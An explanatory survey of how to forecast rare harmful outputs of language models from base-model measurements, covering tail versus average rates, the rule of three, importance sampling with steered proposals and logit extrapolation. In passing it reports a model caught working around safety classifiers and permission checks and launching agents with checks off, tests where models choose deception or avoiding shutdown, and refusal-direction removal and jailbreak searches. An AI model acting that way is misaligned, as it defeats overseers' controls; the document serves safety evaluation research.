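# Predicting rare harmful behavior from base-model tail estimates

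## What does a tail estimate measure that an average rate does not?

Developers build a language model in two stages. First they train a neural network to predict text, which produces a base model, a program that continues whatever passage it receives. Then, in post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant or an agent through supervised fine-tuning (showing the model example answers to imitate) or reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this sequence, in which post-training is meant to bring the model's behavior into line with a written set of values.

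It would be useful to forecast the finished assistant's worst behavior from measurements of the base model. Two possible measurements are an average rate and a tail estimate. An average rate is the share of harmful (or refused) outputs over a whole test set, such as mean toxicity or refusal rate. A tail estimate measures the extremes, either a very small probability of harm or the highest probabilities of harm among many queries. Two models can have the same average rate but very different tails, and a common kind of safety test cannot distinguish them no matter how large the test is.

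### How a query gets a probability of harm

At each position in its output, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same query can produce different answers. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible outputs as a tree with one branch per token at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, the tree has about 10^470 leaves, so nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs exactly.

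The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Values near 0 make the software pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), and large values flatten the distribution toward uniform. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the unlikely one falls to about 0.01% at T = 0.5. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature does not remove the tail, because every token keeps some positive probability. But temperature can affect whether a test finds harmful behavior. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt and got no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

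A judge decides which outputs count as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues list a word blacklist, a trained classifier and human moderators as possible judges. If the judge gives scores, the estimate also depends on the cut-off for harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a classifier that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given probabilities at least as high from the same outputs.

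*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), as the probability that an output sampled for x shows the harmful behavior, given a fixed model, temperature and judge. Two queries can both get a harmless first output even if one produces the harmful behavior once in fifty samples and the other once in a million. Their elicitation probabilities capture this difference, which a single yes-or-no result for each query cannot.

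Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model and on the eliciting procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same, so the rate is not a property of the model alone.

Base models make this worse, because a base model given a bare question may answer it or may continue with five more questions, as a web page might. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models on software and research tasks, and they argue for treating these models as text continuers, not as unfinished chat models. They present each task as a log for the model to continue, starting with a few steps from another model's attempt. Every model they compare gets the same opening. A harm probability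 for a base model needs some framing of this kind, and a different framing could give a different probability.

### Rare outputs and rare queries

Harm can be rare in two ways. A model may answer one query harmfully only once in ten thousand times, which is a tail in the distribution of outputs. Or a few queries may produce harm often while nearly all others are safe, which is a tail in the distribution of queries. Angell and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that safety testing has concentrated on the queries, usually sampling only one or a few outputs from each.

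They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety training). With one greedy output per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.0, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest figures of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Taking more samples can also change which of two models looks safer.

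The experiment used post-trained models, so it shows only that output tails survive safety training. The jump is less alarming than it looks, because a request counts if at least one of its 10,000 outputs is harmful, and an elicitation probability of 0.0001 makes that more likely than not. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so a greedy test misses any probability of harm that leaves the top choice unchanged (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

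The two kinds of rarity need different tests. Suppose Model A has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 on every query, while Model B has 0.1 on one query in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.0001, since 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If we test each model on 1,000 randomly drawn queries, with one output per query, each draw has a 0.0001 chance of producing harm with either model. Both models therefore have a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of producing no harmful output in the test.

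A bigger test of the same kind does not help distinguish A from B. It still samples one output from each fresh query, which gives information only about the average rate, so the number of harmful outputs follows the same distribution for both at any test size.

Someone who found the worst query and kept trying it would notice the difference quickly. If each try fails with probability p, all n independent tries come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

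1 − (1 − p)^n.

Model A's queries are all equally risky, so ten tries at any one of them produce at least one harmful response with probability 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 0.1%. Ten tries at Model B's worst query do so with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

The two models differ in how often harmful outputs repeat on the same query. If two outputs are drawn from the same random query, the chance that both are harmful is 0.0001², or one in a hundred million, for Model A and 0.001 × 0.1², or one in a hundred thousand, for Model B. Model B's chance is a thousand times higher, but still so low that seeing the difference takes a great deal of sampling.

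Published rates leave the same ambiguity. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, more rarely, launching other agents with permission checks switched off. That upper limit happens to equal the average in the example. Taken alone, it could reflect a weak tendency in every situation or a strong tendency in only a few.

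### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a test of n trials finds no harm. The 95% upper bound on p, the probability of harm per trial, is the value at which a clean result would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30. The bound is one-sided. Nazeri and colleagues use an exact two-sided interval, which at the same 95% level has an upper end near 3.7/n.

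For 1,000 clean outputs the bound is 0.003, thirty times the true average of Model A or Model B. The bound applies only to the average over the distribution the queries came from. A model that always fails on one query in a thousand would pass a 1,000-query test 37% of the time. Bounding the failure rate on one particular query at 0.0001 this way takes 30,000 clean outputs to that query alone.

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's belief about the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.001 or half that. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps distinguish them. If the rate is instead either 0.01 or 0.005, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. An ordinary benchmark can therefore be useful for measuring common harms, but it is too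 small to measure rare ones.

### Three measures of risk at scale

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that handle billions of queries a day. In it, Jones and colleagues define three measures of what might happen when a model receives n queries from a given distribution.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when each query gets a single output:

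1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

For the two invented models and 10,000 random queries, they come out as follows.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001 | 0.1 (almost certainly) |
| Behavior frequency above τ = 0.05 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Aggregate risk, averaged over random draws of queries | 63% | 63% |

Aggregate risk does not distinguish the models, because with randomly drawn queries and one output each, it depends only on the average rate. If that rate were known exactly, aggregate risk could be computed without a tail estimate. But a 1,000-query test does not measure the rate precisely, especially when a few rare queries account for most of it. Aggregate risk can also be high when no single query is bad, as with Model A, and Jones and colleagues found such cases in their experiments. In an example from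 Angell and colleagues, a deployed model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. It produces one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is again about 63%.

Behavior frequency depends on the threshold τ. At τ = 0.05, Model A looks safer than Model B, but at 0.00005 it looks far worse, because every query to Model A exceeds the threshold, compared with one in a thousand for Model B. Worst-query risk has no threshold, but it has to be interpreted with the number of queries, because the maximum can't fall as queries are added. Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory to extrapolate it from a small test to a much larger one.

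### Forecasting across post-training

In that work, the model stays fixed while the number of queries grows. The experiments included the base models of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, but each forecast used a model's test results to predict that same model's risk. Angell and colleagues also extrapolate from tested queries to unseen ones for a fixed model. Predicting a post-trained model's risk from its base model is harder because the model changes between the measurement and the outcome.

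The central question is whether, across many base models, a tail estimate predicts worst-query risk after post-training better than the average rate does. Both predictors are computed on the base model before post-training, using a given set of test queries, framing, temperature and judge. The tail estimate could be, for example, the worst-query risk over the test queries. The outcome is the post-trained model's worst-query risk over a stated and much larger number of queries.

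One can also ask which queries to a single base model will still be dangerous afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the natural place to measure is the model a run starts from, which may be a base model or one that developers have already fine-tuned. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), for example, uses measurements on the starting model to forecast which flaw in the scoring a run will exploit.

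The outcome should be chosen as carefully as the predictor. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied two base models and eighteen post-training runs on math problems that the base models rarely solved. Signals available before training, such as the base model's success rate, captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in accuracy after training, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in how much accuracy had risen. Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement because it partly reflects the starting accuracy. The same could well be true of harm. A base-model tail estimate might then correlate with later risk just because queries that elicit harmful behavior before training still do so to some extent afterward. The average rate might correlate with later risk for the same reason, so the two predictors need to be compared.

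Sometimes the right approach is to post-train the model and test the result, but post-training takes time and money, and a developer choosing among several versions of a base model would have to post-train each one. Qin and colleagues, writing about agent skills, add that fine-tuning every version first also changes the model being measured. With a forecast made before post-training, the developer can still change the training data, pick another version, or focus safety training on the queries that look worst.

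Using the base model also has a statistical advantage, because a behavior that post-training makes very rare may still be common enough there to count. If the base model produces the behavior once in a hundred outputs, a few thousand samples are enough to measure the rate well. If the assistant produces it once in a million, then by the rule of three, it would take three million outputs without the behavior just to establish that the rate is no higher than that.

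## How well do average rates measured before post-training predict behavior after it?

A tail estimate takes more sampling than an average rate, so it has to predict behavior better to be worth using. It is hard to say how well average rates predict behavior, because few researchers have measured the same models before and after post-training. A fair comparison needs several base models that differ only in their training data, and these are expensive to train. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the cost of one fairly small model, including post-training, at about $35,000.

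### Early measures of toxicity

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), one of the first large tests of base models, already went beyond average scores. It cut 100,000 sentences of web text in half and had five base models continue each first half 25 times. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. The paper reports two figures for each model, both of which depend on the repeated sampling. The first, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all the prompts. The second is the share of prompts that produce at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

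On prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity score of 0.52 over 25 continuations per prompt, and half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. If all those prompts were equally risky, that would mean about a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation. A test with one continuation per prompt would have made the same model look much less toxic.

These are tail measures, but they don't reach far into the tail. If a prompt elicits a toxic continuation 1% of the time, 25 samples have only a 22% chance of including one. And since the last step averages over prompts, a few prompts that elicit very toxic text barely change the result. Gehman and colleagues counted such prompts separately and found 1,225 that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from every base model. They also tried several ways of detoxifying GPT-2. Further training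 on non-toxic text, one of these methods, cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 48% to 23%. But 327 prompts still drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from every model in the study, including the detoxified versions.

The classifier adds its own error. On a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs, its scores correlated with the researchers' judgments at only 0.65, compared with 0.83 on text written by people.

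Later work gave some support to using the plain average. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 base and post-trained models on a benchmark covering 17 languages, with ten continuations per prompt. They computed the mean toxicity score and both older measures, saw similar trends in all three, and so mostly reported the mean. If the three always agreed, the mean would be enough, without the repeated sampling that the other two require.

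Mean toxicity and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation don't always rank models the same way. Among six multilingual models tested on widely used languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest mean toxicity, 0.197, but the lowest share of prompts with a toxic continuation, 26.4%. Mild cases can explain a result like this because they are common and all add to the mean. Suppose every output of one model scores 0.2, while another model scores 0.1 on 99% of its outputs and 0.95 on the rest. The first has the higher mean (0.2 against about 0.11), but none of its outputs would be classified as toxic.

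### When a more toxic base model became a less toxic assistant

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of an average rate measured before post-training failing to predict behavior after it. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The forum text made the base models more toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, the model with 10% forum text scored 46.1 out of 100 for toxicity, against 31.2 for the model with none.

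Post-training reversed the order of the two models. After supervised fine-tuning, the model with forum text had a toxicity score of 25.8, and the clean one 28.0. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 13.0 and 29.7. A second set of prompts showed the same reversal. The gap after supervised fine-tuning is only about two points, so most of the evidence for the reversal comes from the results after preference training. The benefit shrank when the forum's share reached 20%, though that model was still less toxic than the clean one.

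Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text never forms a distinct internal representation of toxicity. In their view, it stores the concept in directions of its activation space that it also uses for other things, so post-training can't suppress toxicity without disturbing those other things. In a tiny artificial model, adding examples of a rare pattern separated that pattern from the others. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence from language models is weaker. Simple classifiers reading the activations recognized toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained on the most forum text than in the one trained on clean text.

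An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 82% of harmful requests to the base model trained with 10% forum text and 80% of those to the clean base model. This 2-point gap is much smaller than the 15-point gap in their average toxicity.

Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal, although their results otherwise support predicting from average rates. They built eleven versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter base model, which differed in how much text about AI systems their training data contained and in whether the AIs in that text behaved well. All eleven then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of questions on which each version picked the misaligned action.

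| Change to the base model's training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added (six versions) | 1–9% | 12–24% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| No change | 45% | 35% |
| Text about misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| The same, added only in roughly the last tenth of training | 67% | 45% |
| The same, added only at the very end | 74% | 46% |

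The rank correlation between the two columns across all eleven versions is 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This is a good forecast overall, but nearly all of it comes from the large gaps between groups. Within the six versions trained on text about well-behaved AI, which were the best candidates, the rank correlation is 0.03, so the base-model rate did not help in choosing among them.

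All six also got worse in post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which dealt with toxicity and dangerous requests, and the test, which dealt with deception and power-seeking. The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout improved instead, going from worse than the unchanged model to better. They cite work by Li and colleagues as a possible explanation. Exposure to such text can't fully explain the improvement, though, because the two versions that were trained on the same kind of text only late in training stayed the worst of all.

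This is the largest controlled comparison of its kind, but it has only one training run per version. It used no reinforcement learning, and it tested models with a forced choice between two written options, which is very different from an agent acting on its own.

### Differences that disappear and sometimes return

Safety training can push every model's measured rate so low that the models can no longer be ranked. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model with one trained on safer text. To make the text safer, the researchers rewrote harmful passages to add context and warnings, and added dialogues in which an assistant refuses and lessons about why some requests are harmful. The standard base model went along with 44% of harmful prompts and the safer one with 11%. The paper describes the rates as near zero for every model after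 instruction tuning that included examples of refusals.

Then they fine-tuned the models again, on nothing but math word problems. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8%, against 8.4% for the safest setup. The base-model ranking had come back. In this case the average rate of the base model forecast something that a test of the finished assistant missed. (Maini and colleagues also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled in this step, which would put it closer to 10% than to zero beforehand. The difference may have been partly visible all along.)

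Assistants with low rates of harmful behavior are hard to rank. If one assistant answers 0.1% of harmful requests and another answers 0.2%, a test with 520 requests should produce, on average, about 0.5 harmful outputs from the first and 1 from the second. Their measured order is then mostly luck, so no predictor could forecast it reliably, whether it uses average rates or tail estimates.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that the safety ranking of base models mostly held after post-training. It compared four models that got the safer material from the start of pretraining, from 20% of the way through, from 60%, or not at all. Before that point, each model was trained only on text that a filter had rated safe. With ordinary sampling, the 20% and 60% models were the safest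 both as base models and after instruction tuning. After further tuning on math, starting at 20% worked best. The model trained only on filtered text was the least safe of the four base models. This fits an earlier result from Maini and colleagues, in which training only on the safest text led to a rate of 43.8% after the math tuning, worse than the 38.8% from unfiltered text.

The ranking depended on the sampling method. Some of the models had learned to attach a special tag to harmful text, and Sam and colleagues also tried a search method that drops any partial answer likely to lead to that tag. Under that method, the model trained with safety material from the start ranked best at all three stages. Under an automated jailbreak search with ordinary sampling, there was no noticeable difference between the four models, so the order that held on ordinary harmful requests did not extend to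 optimized attacks.

The base-model ranking doesn't reliably return, either. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) measured toxicity in four published base models, the developers' instruction-tuned versions, and those versions after further tuning on Dolly. Dolly is a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. Each model gave one greedy answer to each of 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts.

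| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |

Instruction tuning kept the order except for the two Gemma models, whose rates of 1.1% and 0.6% correspond to roughly 26 and 14 toxic outputs. Further tuning reversed the ranking, so the least and most toxic base models swapped places. This comparison can't establish why, because it covers only four models from two developers, each with its own post-training recipe. It does show that tuning on harmless-looking data can make a forecast fail even when it worked after instruction tuning.

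The overall rate can also fall while the rate for one category of prompts rises. Llama-2-7B became less toxic overall with instruction tuning, but its toxicity rate on prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15%. That category had only 100 prompts, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

### Base models and refusals

Refusal rates also cannot rank base models if all of them refuse almost nothing, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) notes that base models do not refuse harmful requests by default. A model with a low refusal rate may still recognize harm. The paper traced refusal in post-trained models to one direction in the activations, then checked four of the corresponding base models and found that harmful requests already pushed the activations along that direction, while harmless ones did not. Post-training appears to connect this existing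 signal to a new behavior.

Researchers work around this by changing the test. Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into passages for the base model to complete, then gave the tuned models ordinary requests. The base-model figures of 44% and 11% therefore measure a tendency to continue harmful writing, which may differ from a tendency to help someone who asks. A drop from 44% to near zero reflects both the change in the model and the change in the test.

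Even small changes in wording can affect the measured rate. Some phrasings made a base model strongly prefer whichever option came first, so Tice and colleagues averaged every score over eight versions of each question (four phrasings, each with the two options in both orders). A rate from a single phrasing could have looked precise while mostly measuring the preference for the first option.

### Carry-over on individual queries

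A developer may care less about ranking models than about which queries will stay dangerous. The average over a query's outputs predicts this only weakly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, which tends to cause bad behavior on unrelated questions too. They compared each question's average harmlessness score in the fine-tuned model with its score in the original base model, using 50 or 100 outputs per question.

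On 320 questions about harmful topics and on 1,414 everyday questions, the correlation between the base model's average rates and behavior after fine-tuning averaged 0.30. The base model's averages therefore account for about 9% of the variation between questions. The correlation was statistically significant for six of seven models on the harmful topics and three of five on the everyday questions. The kind of fine-tuning used also limits what one can conclude, because developers normally post-train a model to make it safer.

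The same base models contained information that their average scores did not capture. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activations that each question produced before any answer, and this model accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores.

Better predictors may exist outside the base model. In the math experiments described earlier, Duan found that for 17 of 18 post-training runs, one checkpoint from another family of runs was a better predictor of which problems the new run would improve on than the best base-model signal. If the same holds for harmful behavior, a developer who has already post-trained one model may learn more from testing that model than from any average or tail measurement made before post-training.

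### What an average has in its favor

Average rates have the advantage of taking little compute to measure. Hawkins and colleagues needed only 2,400 short outputs per model and ran their experiments on a single rented GPU. The full procedure of Gehman and colleagues takes 2.5 million outputs per model, about a thousand times as many, and still reaches only a shallow part of the tail.

Averages are also stable when the behavior is common. With 1,000 independent outputs and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point. Tice and colleagues had standard errors of two points or less for their base models, even including variation between phrasings. The gaps of 20 or 30 points between their groups of models are far too large for sampling noise to explain, and they mostly remained after post-training. An average rate is a reasonable way to rule out the worst candidates, but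 it was much less useful for separating candidates with similar rates.

A tail estimate could do better on those close comparisons if it detected severe behavior that the mean dilutes. But it too describes the model before post-training. If more exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove, as Li and colleagues argue, a base model with a worse tail could also end up safer after post-training, and the tail estimate would misrank the models for the same reason as the average.

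## How can harmful outputs too rare to sample be estimated?

Testing whether a base model can be used to predict an assistant's worst behavior requires measuring harm before and after post-training. Plain sampling is often enough for the base model, but for the assistant, the number of outputs needed grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. If a query has a 0.0001 probability of eliciting a harmful output, estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its true value takes about a million outputs. For a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 10^11 in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

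### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model that produces harm more often, the proposal model, and then corrects for the substitution. Take a single query. Let M(y) be the probability that the model under test produces the output y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of the harmful outputs:

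p = Σ M(y) × h(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(y) × [M(y) / Q(y)] × h(y).

The new sum is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal model, in which each harmful output has weight M(y)/Q(y). To estimate p, one draws k outputs from the proposal model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k. Each draw contributes p on average, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true value over many repetitions, even if k is small. The weights are easy to compute because M(y) and Q(y) are both products of token probabilities.

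The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the model under test can. A proposal model that samples only from the few most likely tokens at each step may be unable to produce some of these outputs, and the estimate then leaves them out.

The ideal proposal produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the model under test. Every weight then equals p, and one draw gives the exact answer. Unfortunately, its formula contains p, the number we want to find. Yang and colleagues work out what a less perfect proposal costs. If a share r of its outputs is harmful, the variance of the estimate is

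(p² / k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces harm. D, a chi-square divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful outputs. D is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor.

### When a few weights dominate

Suppose the model under test can answer a query harmfully in two ways, bluntly or after a disclaimer. For simplicity, each way counts as a single output. The table compares two invented proposal models.

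| | Blunt answer | Answer with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model under test | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| Probability under the even proposal | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weight with the even proposal | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Probability under the lopsided proposal | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Weight with the lopsided proposal | 0.00004 | 8 |

Both proposals produce harmful outputs about half the time. With the even proposal, 500 draws include about 250 harmful outputs, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the true value. The standard error is about 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need about five million outputs to get an equally small standard error.

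With the lopsided proposal, 500 draws have a 99.5% chance of including no answer with a disclaimer. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 0.5% of runs, a single disclaimer answer adds 8/500 and raises the estimate to about 0.016, 160 times the true value. The estimate is still unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but its variance is more than six times that of plain sampling. A typical run also shows no sign of the problem, because all its harmful outputs have the same weight. Yang and colleagues similarly note that effective sample size, a common check on how much the observed weights vary, can look adequate when the proposal has missed a whole kind of harmful output.

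An output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so long outputs are more likely to have large weights. If the model under test gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, in general, roughly e^D draws are enough, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the target distribution and the proposal. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) takes the target to be the original distribution restricted to the event. Here, the event is a harmful output from the model under test.

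For the even proposal the rule gives 2 draws, and for the lopsided one about 7,000. But the lopsided proposal produces a disclaimer answer only once in 100,000 draws, so 7,000 draws will usually miss 80% of the harm. The rule gives too few draws here because it averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that this reduces the influence of rare, very large weights, whereas they dominate the chi-square divergence. To account for this, the full theorem adds a term that depends on the chance that a weight is far above the average on the log scale. That chance is 80% here, so the theorem gives no guarantee at 7,000 draws.

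### Steered copies as proposal models

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs but not its parameters. For harmful requests, they partly suppressed the activation direction associated with refusal. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but it also makes the proposal model less similar to the model under test, so the importance weights vary more.

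Two techniques kept the steered model close to the original. With mixing, each token is sampled from a blend of the two models' probabilities. If the original has a share α of the blend, the ratio of a token's original probability to its blended probability can't exceed 1/α, and every output the original can produce remains possible. These ratios multiply across tokens, so the cap on a whole output's weight is weak, reaching 2^100 for 100 tokens with α = 0.5. Choosing one of the two models at random for each complete output would instead cap the entire weight at 1/α. With switching, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original finishes the answer, so only the tokens before the switch affect the weight.

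The steering strength, mixing share and switch point still have to be chosen. Angell and colleagues wanted the combination with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal proposal. They couldn't sample from the ideal, so they used the cross-entropy method. They generated outputs under randomly chosen settings, weighted the harmful ones by importance sampling, and picked the combination that gave those outputs the highest weighted average log-probability. They did this on 10% of the queries and used the chosen settings for all of them.

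They tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests described earlier, using 1,000 proposal outputs per request. Most estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs. Overall, importance sampling matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. The selected proposal also had a lower error than versions with other steering strengths on all five models.

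The brute-force outputs are the source of the repeated-sampling figures given earlier for two of the models. The table shows all five.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy output | At least once in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples it answered more.

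Importance sampling also worked for behavior other than compliance with harmful requests. In tests of sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The evidence is much weaker for the smallest probabilities. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful outputs, where the method would be most useful. Even one harmful output in 10,000 is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. For one request to Phi-4, they report an estimate of 5 × 10^−12, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check. A proposal that missed one kind of harmful answer could also produce an estimate that low.

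The tests covered only single-turn answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. The proposed extension to reasoning models includes the reasoning tokens in the weight, which would make it a product of many more ratios.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe variant of the model but avoids weights altogether. It blends the two models' logits, the raw scores that the software converts into token probabilities:

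blended logits = α × (logits of the model under test) + (1 − α) × (logits of the less safe variant).

At α = 0 this is the less safe variant, and at α = 1 it is the model under test. In between, harmful outputs are common enough to count. In experiments on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed, the logarithm of the harmful rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the rate was well below 100%. The method extends this line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate for the model under test is 0.001%.

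The method first finds which part of the path to use. Starting at α = 0.95, it lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten outputs per step, until at least half the outputs are harmful. It then raises α back toward 1, sampling up to 100 outputs per step, and stops when a step produces no harmful outputs. Finally, it fits the line to the rates of harmful outputs.

The test used requests from a set of 200 on which Qwen 3 4B had produced no harm in 100 outputs. The task was to distinguish requests that led to harm at least once in 100,000 outputs from those that never did. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling. But the score (the area under the ROC curve) depends only on how the requests are ranked, so it would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too low. The importance sampling in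 this comparison was also a weaker competitor than Angell and colleagues' method, because it sampled directly from the less safe copy without their mixing, switching or selection.

One objection is that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the model under test uses one insult once in a million outputs and another once in 100,000, while the less safe variant often uses the first and almost never the second. Moving toward the variant then makes only the first insult more common, and extending the line back to the model under test gives an estimate of about one in a million, less than a tenth of the true total. A lopsided proposal causes the same problem in importance sampling, but there more draws would eventually correct the estimate, whereas here they only fit the wrong line more precisely. One suggested remedy is to limit how far the blend can raise any token's probability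 above its value in the model under test, so that the less safe variant can't dominate the blend.

### The base model as a proposal

When the model under test was post-trained from a base model, that base model is an obvious candidate for the proposal. The developer already has it, it normally uses the same vocabulary, and it produces harmful text often enough to sample.

Using it would also split the assistant's elicitation probability for any query into the base model's elicitation probability times the average weight of the base model's harmful outputs. If the base model answers a query harmfully 5% of the time and the assistant 0.01% of the time, the average weight is 0.002, meaning post-training made harmful outputs 500 times less likely on this query. The base model's most dangerous queries will also be the assistant's most dangerous ones only if the average weight doesn't vary too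 much between queries.

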